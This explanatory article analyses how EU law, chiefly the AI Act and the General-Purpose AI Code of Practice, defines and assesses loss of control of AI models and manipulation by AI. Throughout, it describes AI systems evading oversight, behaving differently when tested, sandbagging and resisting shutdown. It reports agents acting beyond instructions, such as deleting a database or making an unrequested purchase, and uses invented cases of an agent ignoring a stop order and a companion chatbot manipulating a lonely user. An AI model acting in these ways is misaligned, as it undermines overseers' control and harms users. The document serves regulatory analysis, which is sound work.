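# How European law assesses the risks of losing control of AI and of AI manipulating people

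## The AI Act and the bodies that apply it to AI models

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages until August 2028. It covers AI products, such as chatbots and hiring tools, and the large models on which companies build them. The Act applies to anyone who puts AI on the EU market, wherever they are based, including developers in California and Hangzhou.

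Two of the risks the AI Act covers are unusually hard to measure. One is that people lose the ability to direct an AI model or shut it down. The other is that AI distorts what people believe or how they make decisions. The companies behind the most advanced models must assess both risks, and the European Commission, the EU's executive body, is responsible for checking their work. How useful these checks are depends largely on which tests exist and what each can establish. It also depends on which companies the law requires to assess the risks, who may enforce that requirement, and since when.

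### Rules for systems and rules for models

The *EU AI Act* (2024) treats AI systems and AI models separately. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A model is a component of such a system. Models "do not constitute AI systems on their own", according to Recital 97, which *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) quotes. They become systems once someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. For example, ChatGPT is a system that contains a GPT model, which writes its answers.

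The Act defines "general-purpose AI model" but not "AI model" itself. A general-purpose AI model shows "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. The definition excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before it places them on the market.

The rules for AI systems depend on how the systems are used. The European Commission's *AI Act* page sorts them into four levels of risk. The top level covers nine banned practices, with harmful manipulation and deception listed first. High-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan, come next and carry duties that include risk management and human oversight. Most other systems face transparency rules or no specific rules.

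That kind of scheme doesn't suit general-purpose models well, because nobody can list their uses in advance. Chapter V of the Act therefore puts duties directly on the model provider, the company that develops the model and places it on the EU market. Every provider must document its model, give information to the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with *systemic risk* have considerably more duties.

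The AI Act covers manipulation in its rules for both AI systems and AI models. It bans certain manipulative systems, and a model's capacity to manipulate people at scale can be a systemic risk. Loss of control falls mainly under the rules for models.

### Which models carry systemic risk

Under Article 51, a model enters the systemic-risk class if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission designates it. Under Article 3(64), a model has such capabilities if it is at least as capable as the most advanced general-purpose models.

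The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers). Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition, or of learning that it will, so the duty can arise during training. The provider may argue in the notification that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

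Counting computation is attractive because a company knows the figure, at least roughly, before anyone tests the finished model. But the count does not measure what the model can do. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, point out that advances in reinforcement learning (training by reward) and in the efficient use of computation had undercut the threshold before the EU had properly put it into practice. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that does not require reopening the law.

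Designation is the more flexible tool. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a formal alert from a panel of scientists, and Annex XIII contains the criteria:

- the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, and the computation used
- the kinds of input and output, biological sequences being one example
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how autonomous the model is and which tools it can use
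- reach, with a presumption of high market impact at 10,000 registered business users in the EU, and the number of end-users

A model's autonomy and access to tools are much more directly relevant to loss of control than the amount of computation used to train it. A regulator worried about a small but highly autonomous model would have to base its case on those two factors.

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues for designating a model that falls below the threshold. ESM3, a model for working with proteins, took about 10^24 operations to train, a tenth of the threshold, so the presumption does not apply to it. The paper argues that it should be designated because it works with a specific type of input and output and could help someone through certain stages of creating a biological threat. This is an academic proposal, not a Commission decision,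 but it shows that a model below the threshold is not automatically outside the rules.

A separate provision, Article 3(65), defines systemic risk. The risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, meaning through the products that other companies build on the model.

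On a literal reading of Article 51, high-impact capabilities are enough to classify a model as having systemic risk, even if its safeguards are so good that it poses no such risk. Hacker and colleagues think this cannot be right, and that a model must also exhibit a systemic risk as defined in Article 3(65). The notification procedure partly supports their reading, since it lets a provider argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its capabilities. But it treats this as an exception that the provider must prove, so in practice a model above the threshold will probably be classified as having systemic risk unless its provider can show otherwise.

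The word "specific" is harder to interpret. It could mean that a whole category of risk must be new in the most advanced models, but almost no risk would then qualify, because older models could already help with disinformation or cyberattacks. If it were enough for the most advanced models to have the capability, almost every risk would qualify, even that of a model inventing facts. Hacker and colleagues would prefer a reading closer to this broader one, but conclude that the law supports something in between, where a risk counts if its level, the combination of probability and severity, is significantly higher in the most advanced models than in the rest.

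That conclusion means that a high test score would not be enough, because the assessor would also need to know how an older or weaker model scores. This is a particular problem for manipulation, which Hacker and colleagues name among the harms that can come from a wide range of models. A model can also drop out of the definition when newer models arrive and it is no longer among "the most advanced", even though it is exactly as dangerous as before.

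### Four duties and a voluntary code

Once a model is in the class, Article 55(1) gives its provider four duties. The provider must evaluate the model using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including their sources, whether the risks stem from the model's development, release or use. It must track and document serious incidents and report them without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures. It must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

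The Act contains almost nothing else on the subject. Article 55 does not name specific risks, tests or pass marks. Providers look for those in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025. Thirteen independent experts drew it up, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the Safety and Security chapter ("the Code", for short) deals with Article 55.

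The Code requires signatories with a model in the systemic-risk class to assess four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Hacker and colleagues describe the list as a compromise between negotiators who wanted to concentrate on extreme dangers and others who wanted equal attention for fundamental rights. The first group mostly prevailed. Discrimination, for instance, is assessed only if the provider's own search for risks identifies it.

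The Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) states that the Commission and the AI Board, a committee of member states, have confirmed the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. The Commission has committed to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the Code. Companies that do not sign have the same duties under the Act but must show compliance by other means. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories were expected to face less scrutiny and smaller fines.

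Signing the Code gives a provider less legal protection than some accounts suggest. According to recital 41 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act this summer, codes of practice have limited legal effect and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". A provider may rely on the Code, but the Commission can still conclude that a signatory has broken Article 55. Hacker and colleagues, however, write that signatories who abide by the Code enjoy a "presumption of conformity", which would mean that the authorities must treat them as compliant until someone shows otherwise.

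In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed all three chapters of the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, IBM, Cohere and Aleph Alpha. That total somewhat overstates the Code's reach, since the Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the few companies whose models are advanced enough. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only that chapter. It has therefore made the same commitments as OpenAI on loss of control and manipulation, but must find its own way to prove compliance on copyright and transparency.

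Meta declined to sign in 2025 and is still not on the list. The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on it either. If any of them places a model with systemic risk on the EU market, Article 55 applies in full, but in their case the Commission lacks an agreed description of what a proper assessment should contain.

### Who does what

The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, and no national authority shares that task. Its decisions are legally the Commission's, because the Act treats every reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission. The Office can demand information, examine models and impose fines.

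Since the 2026 amendments, the AI Office has also been solely responsible for many AI *systems*. These are systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model, and systems that belong to very large online platforms and search engines (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU). Exceptions include critical infrastructure and the administration of justice. The AI Office is therefore responsible for OpenAI's own chatbot, while a Spanish authority is responsible for a Spanish retailer's chatbot that runs on an OpenAI model. This arrangement is useful for addressing manipulation because the office that reviews a provider's assessment of its model can also enforce the ban on manipulative systems against the same provider's chatbot.

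National market surveillance authorities, which police product rules in each member state, enforce the rules for most other systems but have no authority over models. If an authority suspects a breach in a system that the AI Office supervises, it can ask the Office to step in, and the Office has four months to announce whether it will. If an authority cannot complete an investigation of a high-risk system because it cannot get information about the model inside, it can ask the Office to obtain that information.

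The AI Board has one representative from each member state. It advises the Commission and tries to keep national practice consistent, but does not investigate companies. The Commission must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion when judging whether a code of practice is adequate.

The Scientific Panel matters more for methods. Its 60 independent experts advise the AI Office on how to evaluate models and which ones to classify as carrying systemic risk, and they can issue the formal alert that may lead to a designation. The panel was due to exist by August 2025 under the official timetable, but the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reported in August 2026 that it had only recently held its first meeting.

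### What applies when

The dates below follow the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and the text of the Act as amended.

| Date | What starts | Changed in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on eight practices, including harmful manipulation | No |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of model providers, including Article 55 | No |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission enforcement of the model duties; enforcement of the bans; transparency rules for chatbots and deepfakes | No |
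| 2 December 2026 | Ninth ban, on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | New |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 | No |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for uses such as hiring, education and credit | Moved from 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI inside regulated products | Moved from 2 August 2027 |

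The changes come from an amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, known as the AI Omnibus. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Commission proposed it in November 2025, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed on it in May 2026. The technical standards that companies needed for the high-risk rules were late, and so were the national authorities. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun.

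It did not change Articles 51 to 55, so the rules on systemic risk have kept their original dates while much of the rest of the Act has been delayed. Until December 2027, these rules and the bans will be the Act's main provisions on loss of control and manipulation. Providers have had to assess these risks since August 2025, but the Commission could not compel them to hand over an assessment, or fine them for a poor one, until 2 August 2026. For models already on the EU market before August 2025, the duties do not apply until August 2027.

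## What European law means by losing control of an AI model

The idea of people losing control of a model comes from Recital 110, a paragraph in the AI Act's preamble. Articles 51 to 55 do not mention it. Recitals create no duties of their own, but courts and regulators use them to interpret the articles, and the Code cites Recital 110 as a basis for its list of mandatory risks.

Recital 110 lists dangers that international work on AI had already identified. One is "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". A model is misaligned in this sense if it pursues something other than what people actually want from it, however competently. The recital separately lists models that copy themselves or train other models, and the effects of tool use, such as a model controlling physical systems or interfering with critical infrastructure.

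It also treats a model's autonomy and access to tools as factors in systemic risk generally. Annex XIII lists both among the criteria for designation.

The definition of losing control comes from Appendix 1.4 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice that deals with systemic risk.

### The outcome and its sources

In the Code, loss of control covers the risks that arise when people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Losing any one of these abilities is enough. For example, a chatbot that followed instructions and could be switched off would still meet the definition if it kept its old behaviour whenever its developer tried to retrain it.

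The definition sets no minimum duration or amount of damage, and it doesn't specify which humans must lose control. An office worker, the company's IT department and the model provider have very different powers over the same model, so one of them may lose control while the others keep it. "Reliably" is also open to interpretation, since a model that ignores one instruction in a thousand is fine for some jobs and unusable for others.

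A further sentence lists where such risks may come from. With explanations drawn partly from elsewhere in the Code, the sources are:

- misalignment with human intent or with human values, such as respect for fundamental rights
- self-reasoning, which includes a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it
- deception, meaning behaviour that systematically creates false beliefs, for example when a model deliberately underperforms in a test
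- self-replication and self-improvement
- resistance to changes in its goals, and power-seeking
- creating or improving other AI without human involvement

The Code says only that loss of control "may emerge" from the sources it lists. A model can deceive its testers while they keep full power to retrain it or switch it off. People can also lose control for a reason that isn't on the list, such as an ordinary software fault. A provider that tests for every listed source and finds nothing has therefore learned something useful but hasn't ruled out loss of control.

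Assessors will mostly have to work with the sources of risk, because nobody can safely stage a large-scale loss of control as a test. Appendix 1.3 sorts a longer list of these sources into capabilities (what a model can do), propensities (what it tends to do), affordances (what its tools and access allow it to do) and features of the model's surroundings. The list includes the capability to evade human oversight and the amount of oversight people actually exercise.

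Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found no consensus on which combination of capabilities and propensities a model would need to cause a loss of control, which smaller skills make them up, or at what level they become dangerous. They therefore recommend focusing on factors outside the model: where people deploy it, what it can access and what it has permission to do. These are also much easier for an outsider to check.

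### How the list of mandatory risks changed

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) listed six mandatory risks. Four were predecessors of today's four, and the other two were large-scale discrimination and the automated use of models for AI research. The draft described loss of control in a single line, as an inability to control powerful, autonomous AI. The final definition is broader because it no longer requires the AI to be powerful or autonomous, but it is also more precise because it specifies three abilities that people might lose.

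The final text still includes automated AI research, as one of the sources of loss of control. Discrimination moved further down, into a long set of examples that providers must draw on when they compile their own list of risks.

The first draft of the Code suggested that models used in AI agents might eventually need their own set of requirements, and the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, open for comment until January 2025, repeated the suggestion. The final Code lists autonomy and tool use as sources of risk but has no separate requirements for agents.

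People concerned with fundamental rights have criticized the shorter list. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) object in *Regulating AI Agents* that unequal treatment now triggers the stricter duties only if it qualifies as a systemic risk. They cite early language models that associated Muslims with violence, and CV-screening tools that disadvantaged candidates by race and gender. If providers treat such problems as belonging to the finished product, perhaps nobody will examine the model, where a fix would work best.

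The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code gave their reason for keeping the list narrow in a statement published with the final text. They had assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would be covered, and they urged the Commission to apply the duties only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. Discrimination doesn't fit that description well, because much older models show it too. Limiting the duties in this way is a fair reading of the word "specific" in the Act. But Recital 110 lists harmful bias and discrimination in the same sentence as problems of control, so the recital alone cannot justify including control problems and leaving out discrimination.

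Another objection is that loss of control is too speculative to regulate. Stix and colleagues take the danger seriously and worry that vague definitions feed this scepticism, although their survey partly supports the sceptics. They reviewed 130 works on the future of AI and found 40 scenarios of loss of control, but only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage.

The Code's recitals apply the precautionary principle, particularly to systemic risks that cannot yet be fully assessed from scientific data. Providers should therefore analyse these risks even when the evidence is limited. Under the recitals, they should also take account of where model development is heading.

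There is also more evidence now. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) report in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and two leading developers disclosed cases of AI agents taking unauthorised action against real systems and people during tests. The institute alone recorded 19 such events. These cases make it hard to argue that models which act against instructions are hypothetical, but they provide much less evidence about whether people could permanently lose control.

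### Why human oversight of a product is not enough

The AI Act also has a rule on human oversight, Article 14, which applies to high-risk systems. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. More specifically, the person in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when something goes wrong
- interpret its output correctly
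- ignore, override or reverse that output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, must assign this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Gardhouse and colleagues consider the deployer's obligations weak. As they read the Act, providers must build in oversight measures or specify them for the deployer, but the deployer has no clear duty to implement the more complex ones.

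DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026) uses an imaginary clerk in a housing office to show how oversight can become a formality. The clerk oversees a tool that ranks applicants. She may move anyone up or down the list, but she has 40 minutes for 200 names, or 12 seconds each, and cannot see what the ranking left out. A better explanation of each score would help her a little, but more time would help much more, and her employer controls that, not the company that designed the tool.

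Even if the housing office did everything right, that would reveal very little about the underlying model. The clerk's stop button works on one product, while the same model may be running in thousands of others. Article 14 also assumes that someone can see what the system is doing and that it will stop when told to. Under the Code, the provider should consider models for which this is not true. If a model conceals its actions, the clerk may see no reason to press the stop button, even if the button works.

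Article 14 applies only from December 2027, and only once there is a high-risk system, whereas assessment under the Code continues throughout the model's lifecycle. That includes development before release, when the developer's own staff may be the model's only users.

Conversely, a provider may show convincingly that its model accepts correction and shuts down on command, but a careless customer can still build it into a product with no usable stop button. Neither assessment can replace the other, but the two are connected because companies that build products need to know how the model behaves to design oversight around it. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act does not require model providers to disclose enough information for companies to do this.

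### AI agents fall between the two sets of rules

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over a series of steps, using tools such as email or a web browser, with limited human supervision. Loss of control is easiest to imagine with agents, and neither set of rules fits them well.

Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but Article 14 covers them only if they are high-risk, which usually depends on what their provider intends them for. A general-purpose agent could be used for nearly anything, and Gardhouse and colleagues report that draft Commission guidelines from May 2026 would treat it as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A bare disclaimer would not be enough if those uses were still feasible and foreseeable. An agent sold for office administration could therefore remain outside Article 14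 if its provider properly excluded hiring and credit decisions.

The wording that keeps an agent out of Article 14 can also deprive a customer who ignores it of the information needed to make the agent safe. Under the 2026 amendments, a customer who turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one takes on the duties of a provider, and the original provider must supply documentation, technical access and information about known failure modes. The original provider is exempt from this duty if it has clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use.

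Some risks are hard to assess at the level of the model because they arise only from a particular combination of model, tools and surroundings. The Code partly addresses this in its recitals, which say that assessments should include the system architecture and other software around the model, as far as these are reasonably foreseeable. But a provider cannot foresee every tool that a customer will connect. Gardhouse and colleagues also point out that the Code contains almost nothing about specific controls for agents, such as an emergency stop built into the model.

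Even a good emergency stop would have limits. An automatic one works only if its designers have anticipated the events that should trigger it, and undoing an agent's work requires an earlier safe state to return to. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone even if the company has backups of its files.

### Competing definitions of loss of control

The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control much more narrowly than the Code does. Its 2025 edition, as quoted by Stix and colleagues, refers to scenarios in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". Bengio also chaired one of the working groups that drafted the Code, so the drafters probably knew of the narrower definition.

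Most of the difference comes from the words "anyone's" and "regaining." "Anyone's" means that control has not been lost as long as somebody still has it. "Regaining" means that a temporary failure doesn't count if people can see how to end it. The Code contains neither condition. Stix and colleagues note that, read literally, it already covers things that have happened, such as a coding agent deleting a company's database despite instructions not to change anything, or OpenAI's Operator agent making a purchase when its user had only asked it to find the cheapest option.

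They do not think the Code should be read that way, and propose three degrees instead:

| Degree | What happens | Concrete scenarios found |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, easy to contain | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, difficult but possible to contain | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | Permanent and maximally severe, such as human extinction | 4 |

The threshold between the lower two degrees is about $1.4 billion of economic damage. Stix and colleagues took the figure from a 2011 US government exercise, which counted a cyberattack as nationally significant at $1 billion, and adjusted it for inflation. They consider only the bounded and strict degrees to be true loss of control.

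They offer two arguments for leaving deviations out of the Code's definition. The first is that none of the 12 concrete scenarios was a mere deviation. This is fairly weak evidence, because people who write scenarios about AI have little reason to describe minor mishaps. The second, a legal argument, is much better. The Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, and a single deleted database doesn't qualify as one because it neither has a significant impact on the EU market nor can spread at scale.

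The scale also has a technical weakness. Stix and colleagues want to capture both severity (how many people a scenario harms, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop). But they use the same estimate of economic damage for both, because the scenarios rarely contain enough detail to separate the two. As a result, the scale cannot distinguish a failure that does little economic damage but cannot be stopped from one that does a lot but is easy to stop.

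### An office agent that keeps working

An invented case illustrates the differences. A company uses an AI agent, built on one of the most advanced models, to handle email and order supplies. The office manager tells it to stop at two o'clock, but it keeps sending messages and placing orders until the IT department revokes its access at three. The damage comes to €4,000.

In a larger version of the case, the same thing happens on the same afternoon in 400,000 offices, and the total damage is €1.6 billion.

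| Definition | One office | 400,000 offices |
|---|---|---|
| The Code, read literally | Loss of control | Loss of control |
| The Code, read with its criteria for systemic risk | Not systemic by itself, but possibly a warning | Probably systemic, if the cause lies in the model's advanced capabilities |
| International AI Safety Report | No, since revoking access ended it | No, since revoking access still works |
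| Stix and colleagues | Deviation | Bounded loss of control, judged by cost |

Under the literal reading of the Code, a nuisance and a disaster both count as loss of control, so it doesn't help much in deciding which cases deserve attention. The International AI Safety Report's definition excludes even the larger case. Stix and colleagues' scale does distinguish the two, but only by cost, because the agent is equally easy to stop in both.

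The answer under the Code's systemic-risk criteria depends on why the agent kept going, which the table leaves out. The software around the model may have queued the manager's message behind unfinished tasks, so that the model never received it. That would be a fault in one product. Alternatively, the model may have received the message and carried on because it gave more weight to finishing the job. In that case, other products built on the model could have the same problem, and €4,000 of damage at a single office would be an early sign of a much bigger risk. Only someone with the agent's logs could tell which happened, because the manager sees the same thing in both cases.

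None of the definitions deals well with how long people are without control. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) argues that the Code's definition is too incomplete to guide consistent oversight, and proposes one for AI that companies use internally. Under its definition, people have lost control if they cannot constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes an AI makes "within the time window required to prevent serious organisational or societal harms". An hour without control is tolerable if the agent is ordering printer paper that the company can send back, but far too long if the agent can change the settings of a power station.

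This version is more practical for a regulator because it replaces a vague question about control with a comparison between how long it takes to stop an agent and how long it takes for serious harm to occur. A company can measure the first by running a drill, and an inspector can ask to see the result. The second is harder to estimate and requires a detailed account of what could go wrong. Drill results may also be misleading, since a model that recognises the drill might behave differently in a real emergency.

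### What the Commission's ethics advisers recommend

In November 2026, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the Commission, addressed human control of AI in a joint statement with the Commission's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors. The statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, argues that traditional guard rails are no longer enough and that the EU should enforce the AI Act without weakening it. Under its approach, lower-risk uses may go ahead more quickly, while deployments that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse need stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards.

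That list usefully departs from the AI Act, whose high-risk rules depend mainly on what a system is for and so might not cover the office agent. Under the advisers' approach, the agent might need stronger oversight simply because it is highly autonomous or because some of its actions are hard to undo. The Code already says that difficulty of reversal contributes to a risk being systemic, but reversibility plays no comparable role in Article 14.

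The advisers also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI systems independently of the companies and non-European actors that develop them, and to learn from near misses as well as failures. If the Commission followed this advice, an agent that ignored an instruction for an hour and did little damage would be worth investigating, whether or not the incident met a definition of loss of control.

The statement is less helpful on what human control consists of. It calls for protecting "human agency", and DG Humana asks whether this means the agency of the operator, the overseer or the person affected by the system's decisions. The statement also describes people, organisations and whole societies as increasingly dependent on AI. A company that can shut down its AI agent at any time but no longer has staff who know how to do the work has lost a kind of control that the Code's definition does not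 cover. The advice is not binding, and the Commission can leave the definition as it is.

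## When manipulation by AI is banned and when it counts as a systemic risk

Article 5 of the AI Act and the Code both address manipulation by AI, but cover different dangers. Article 5 bans certain AI systems that lead people into harmful decisions, and the ban can apply even if there is only one victim. Under the Code, providers of the most advanced models must assess whether a model could help distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of a few powerful people.

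Article 5 contains two relevant bans. Article 5(1)(a), the *manipulation ban*, concerns the techniques a system uses. Article 5(1)(b), the *exploitation ban*, protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability, or social or economic situation. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) provide the most detailed reading of both. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the bans mean.

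### What the manipulation ban requires

To apply the manipulation ban, an authority must establish four things:

- someone placed an AI system on the EU market, put it into service or used it
- the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques
- the techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour, meaning that they appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to one they would not otherwise have made
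- this causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to

A plausible causal link must also connect the technique to the decision and the decision to the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* counts this as a fifth condition, which seems right because a case could fail on it alone.

The Act does not define any of the three kinds of technique. Subliminal techniques work outside conscious awareness. The textbook example is an image shown too briefly for anyone to notice, but the European Commission also includes misdirection and tricks that alter a user's sense of time. A regulator is much more likely to come across these in a real app than hidden images.

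Purposefully manipulative techniques typically exploit cognitive biases or psychological weaknesses in a way that undermines free choice. The European Commission doesn't take "purposefully" to mean that somebody must have intended the manipulation. A system may learn to manipulate from its training data, or because manipulating the people who rate its answers gets it better ratings. The ban can cover such a system even if its developer didn't intend this. It doesn't cover manipulation that is "merely incidental", as long as the provider has taken appropriate precautions against significant harm. The Commission offers no test for telling incidental manipulation from a learned technique, which could be very hard to do with a large language model.

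Deceptive techniques involve false or misleading information that changes what people do. A chatbot that clones a relative's voice to ask for money is a clear example. Ordinary hallucinations, where a model invents facts, will usually fall outside the ban if the provider has warned users, built in safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive areas such as health and elections.

The European Commission gives another example of deception, in which a system learns to recognise when it is being evaluated, behaves well until the evaluation ends, and then returns to its old behaviour. The Code treats such behaviour as a possible source of loss of control. In principle, an authority could also apply the manipulation ban to it, because the Act also counts harm to people other than those deceived. The authority would have to show that the testers would have decided differently had they known, perhaps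 by holding back the release, and that significant harm was reasonably likely to follow.

The "objective or effect" condition is easier to meet than it was in the original proposal. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, that proposal covered only systems whose purpose was to distort behaviour, and the European Parliament's amendments led to the addition of effects. An authority can rely on a design document that shows the objective or, without one, on what the system does to people.

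The European Commission borrows its test for distortion from the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's main law against misleading and aggressive selling. Under that directive, it is enough to prove that a practice was likely to change an average consumer's decision, without proving that it actually changed anyone's. The Commission wants authorities to apply the same approach to the average member of the group that a system targets. If the system tailors its messages to each person, authorities may look at the effect on a specific individual instead.

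This reading is open to challenge because, in the text of Article 5(1)(a), "reasonably likely" refers to the harm, whereas the technique must be "causing" people to take a decision. A company could argue that an authority has to show that at least some people actually decided differently. The Commission replies, reasonably, that the AI Act should be consistent with consumer law. But a court might prefer the literal text, especially since the Commission itself wants the bans interpreted narrowly because they carry the highest fines in the Act.

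The harm may be physical, psychological or financial, but it must be significant. The European Commission suggests considering the harm's severity, scale, duration and cumulative effects, whether it is reversible, and how vulnerable the victims are. Bruises and temporary discomfort will normally not be enough. There is no minimum financial loss or list of qualifying diagnoses, so each authority will have to decide what harm is significant.

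### What changes when the victim is vulnerable

The exploitation ban covers any technique, but it applies only if the system exploits a vulnerability that results from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, and materially distorts behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. An authority doesn't have to show that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision because, according to the European Commission, people with these vulnerabilities already have a reduced capacity to make such decisions.

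Age covers children under 18 and older people. The guidelines give the example of an AI toy that rewards children for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture or handling sharp objects. For disability, the European Commission describes a therapeutic chatbot that exploits its users' limited intellectual capacities to sell them expensive medical products. An app does not exploit disabled people merely because they cannot use it.

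The third category includes people in extreme poverty and ethnic or religious minorities, and can extend to temporary circumstances such as unemployment, heavy debt or migration status. Targeting poor postcodes with advertisements for predatory loans could therefore breach the ban, but targeting people by the model of their phone would not, even though a phone's model gives some indication of income. Accidental bias against poorer people can become exploitation if the company knows that its system unlawfully discriminates, can see that significant harm is likely, and does nothing.

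The European Commission excludes loneliness and grievances from the vulnerabilities covered by the exploitation ban because anyone can experience them. This reason has little to do with how easy someone is to manipulate. A man of 45 who is lonely after a recent divorce may be much easier to pressure than someone between jobs, but only the job-seeker's situation can trigger the exploitation ban. The divorced man has to rely on the manipulation ban, which has more conditions.

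### Where lawful persuasion ends

Persuasion stays legal, including persuasion that appeals to emotion. The European Commission describes a persuader as someone who is open about the attempt, gives accurate information and lets people weigh it up. It describes manipulation as mostly covert and often benefiting the manipulator at the other person's expense. Advertising isn't manipulative in itself. Consent can also make a difference. For example, a language-learning app may use subliminal techniques if its users know about them and freely agree.

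The guidelines contain many examples on both sides of the line, and some of them concern nearly identical products.

| Product | Probably legal | Possibly banned |
|---|---|---|
| Companion app | Human-like and engaging, but unlikely to cause unhealthy dependency | Uses emotional cues to make people dependent, with risks such as suicidal behaviour |
| Health chatbot | Uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking | Steers people into excessive exercise without rest or water |
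| Emotion recognition | Suggests songs to match a listener's mood | Secretly detects a shopper's mood to charge more at a weak moment |
| Products for children | Learning tools and ordinary games | A game with unpredictable rewards, designed to be addictive |

The smoking chatbot is legal even though it uses subliminal influence, the most obviously suspect technique in Article 5, because quitting causes only temporary discomfort, which the health benefits outweigh. The European Commission calls the secret mood detector manipulative, but if it costs each shopper only a few euros, the harm may not be significant enough for a ban. The stated purpose of both bans is to protect people's autonomy, but a company can undermine it quite a lot without breaching either, provided nobody is badly harmed.

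The European Commission also regards compliance with other laws, such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as a sign that a practice is lawful persuasion. Such compliance is weak evidence, because a company can obtain valid consent to process someone's data and then use the data to write messages that the person cannot resist.

### A companion chatbot that pressures a user to stay

Suppose the divorced man uses a companion app that runs on another company's model. Whenever he says goodnight, the chatbot replies that it will be miserable without him, or that it was about to tell him something important. He usually stays for another 40 minutes. After five months he sleeps four hours a night, no longer sees his two closest friends and has received a warning from his employer.

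The app is on the EU market whether or not he pays for it, and releasing it as open source would not exempt it. The company that made the app is the provider of the AI system, while the company that supplied only the model has duties under Chapter V.

The technique is probably not subliminal, since the man can read every word. It may well count as "purposefully manipulative", either because a designer wrote the farewell messages or because the chatbot learned that they keep people talking. It may also be deceptive, since the message about important news was false. It is harder to say whether the chatbot's claim to be miserable is deceptive, because the man knows he is talking to an AI. The European Commission accepts that labelling a chatbot as AI reduces the risk of deception, but thinks some people may be strongly affected anyway.

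An internal memo that set a target for keeping users online past bedtime would be strong evidence of an objective. Without one, the chat logs may be evidence of the effect, since they record when a user tried to leave and how long he stayed.

The company's best defence against the claim that his decision was distorted is that he knew it was late. It could also argue that a friend who begs someone to stay for one more drink does much the same thing. The authority could answer that, under Recital 29 of the Act, the ban also covers influence that people notice but cannot resist. It could add that a friend doesn't do this every night or to thousands of people at once.

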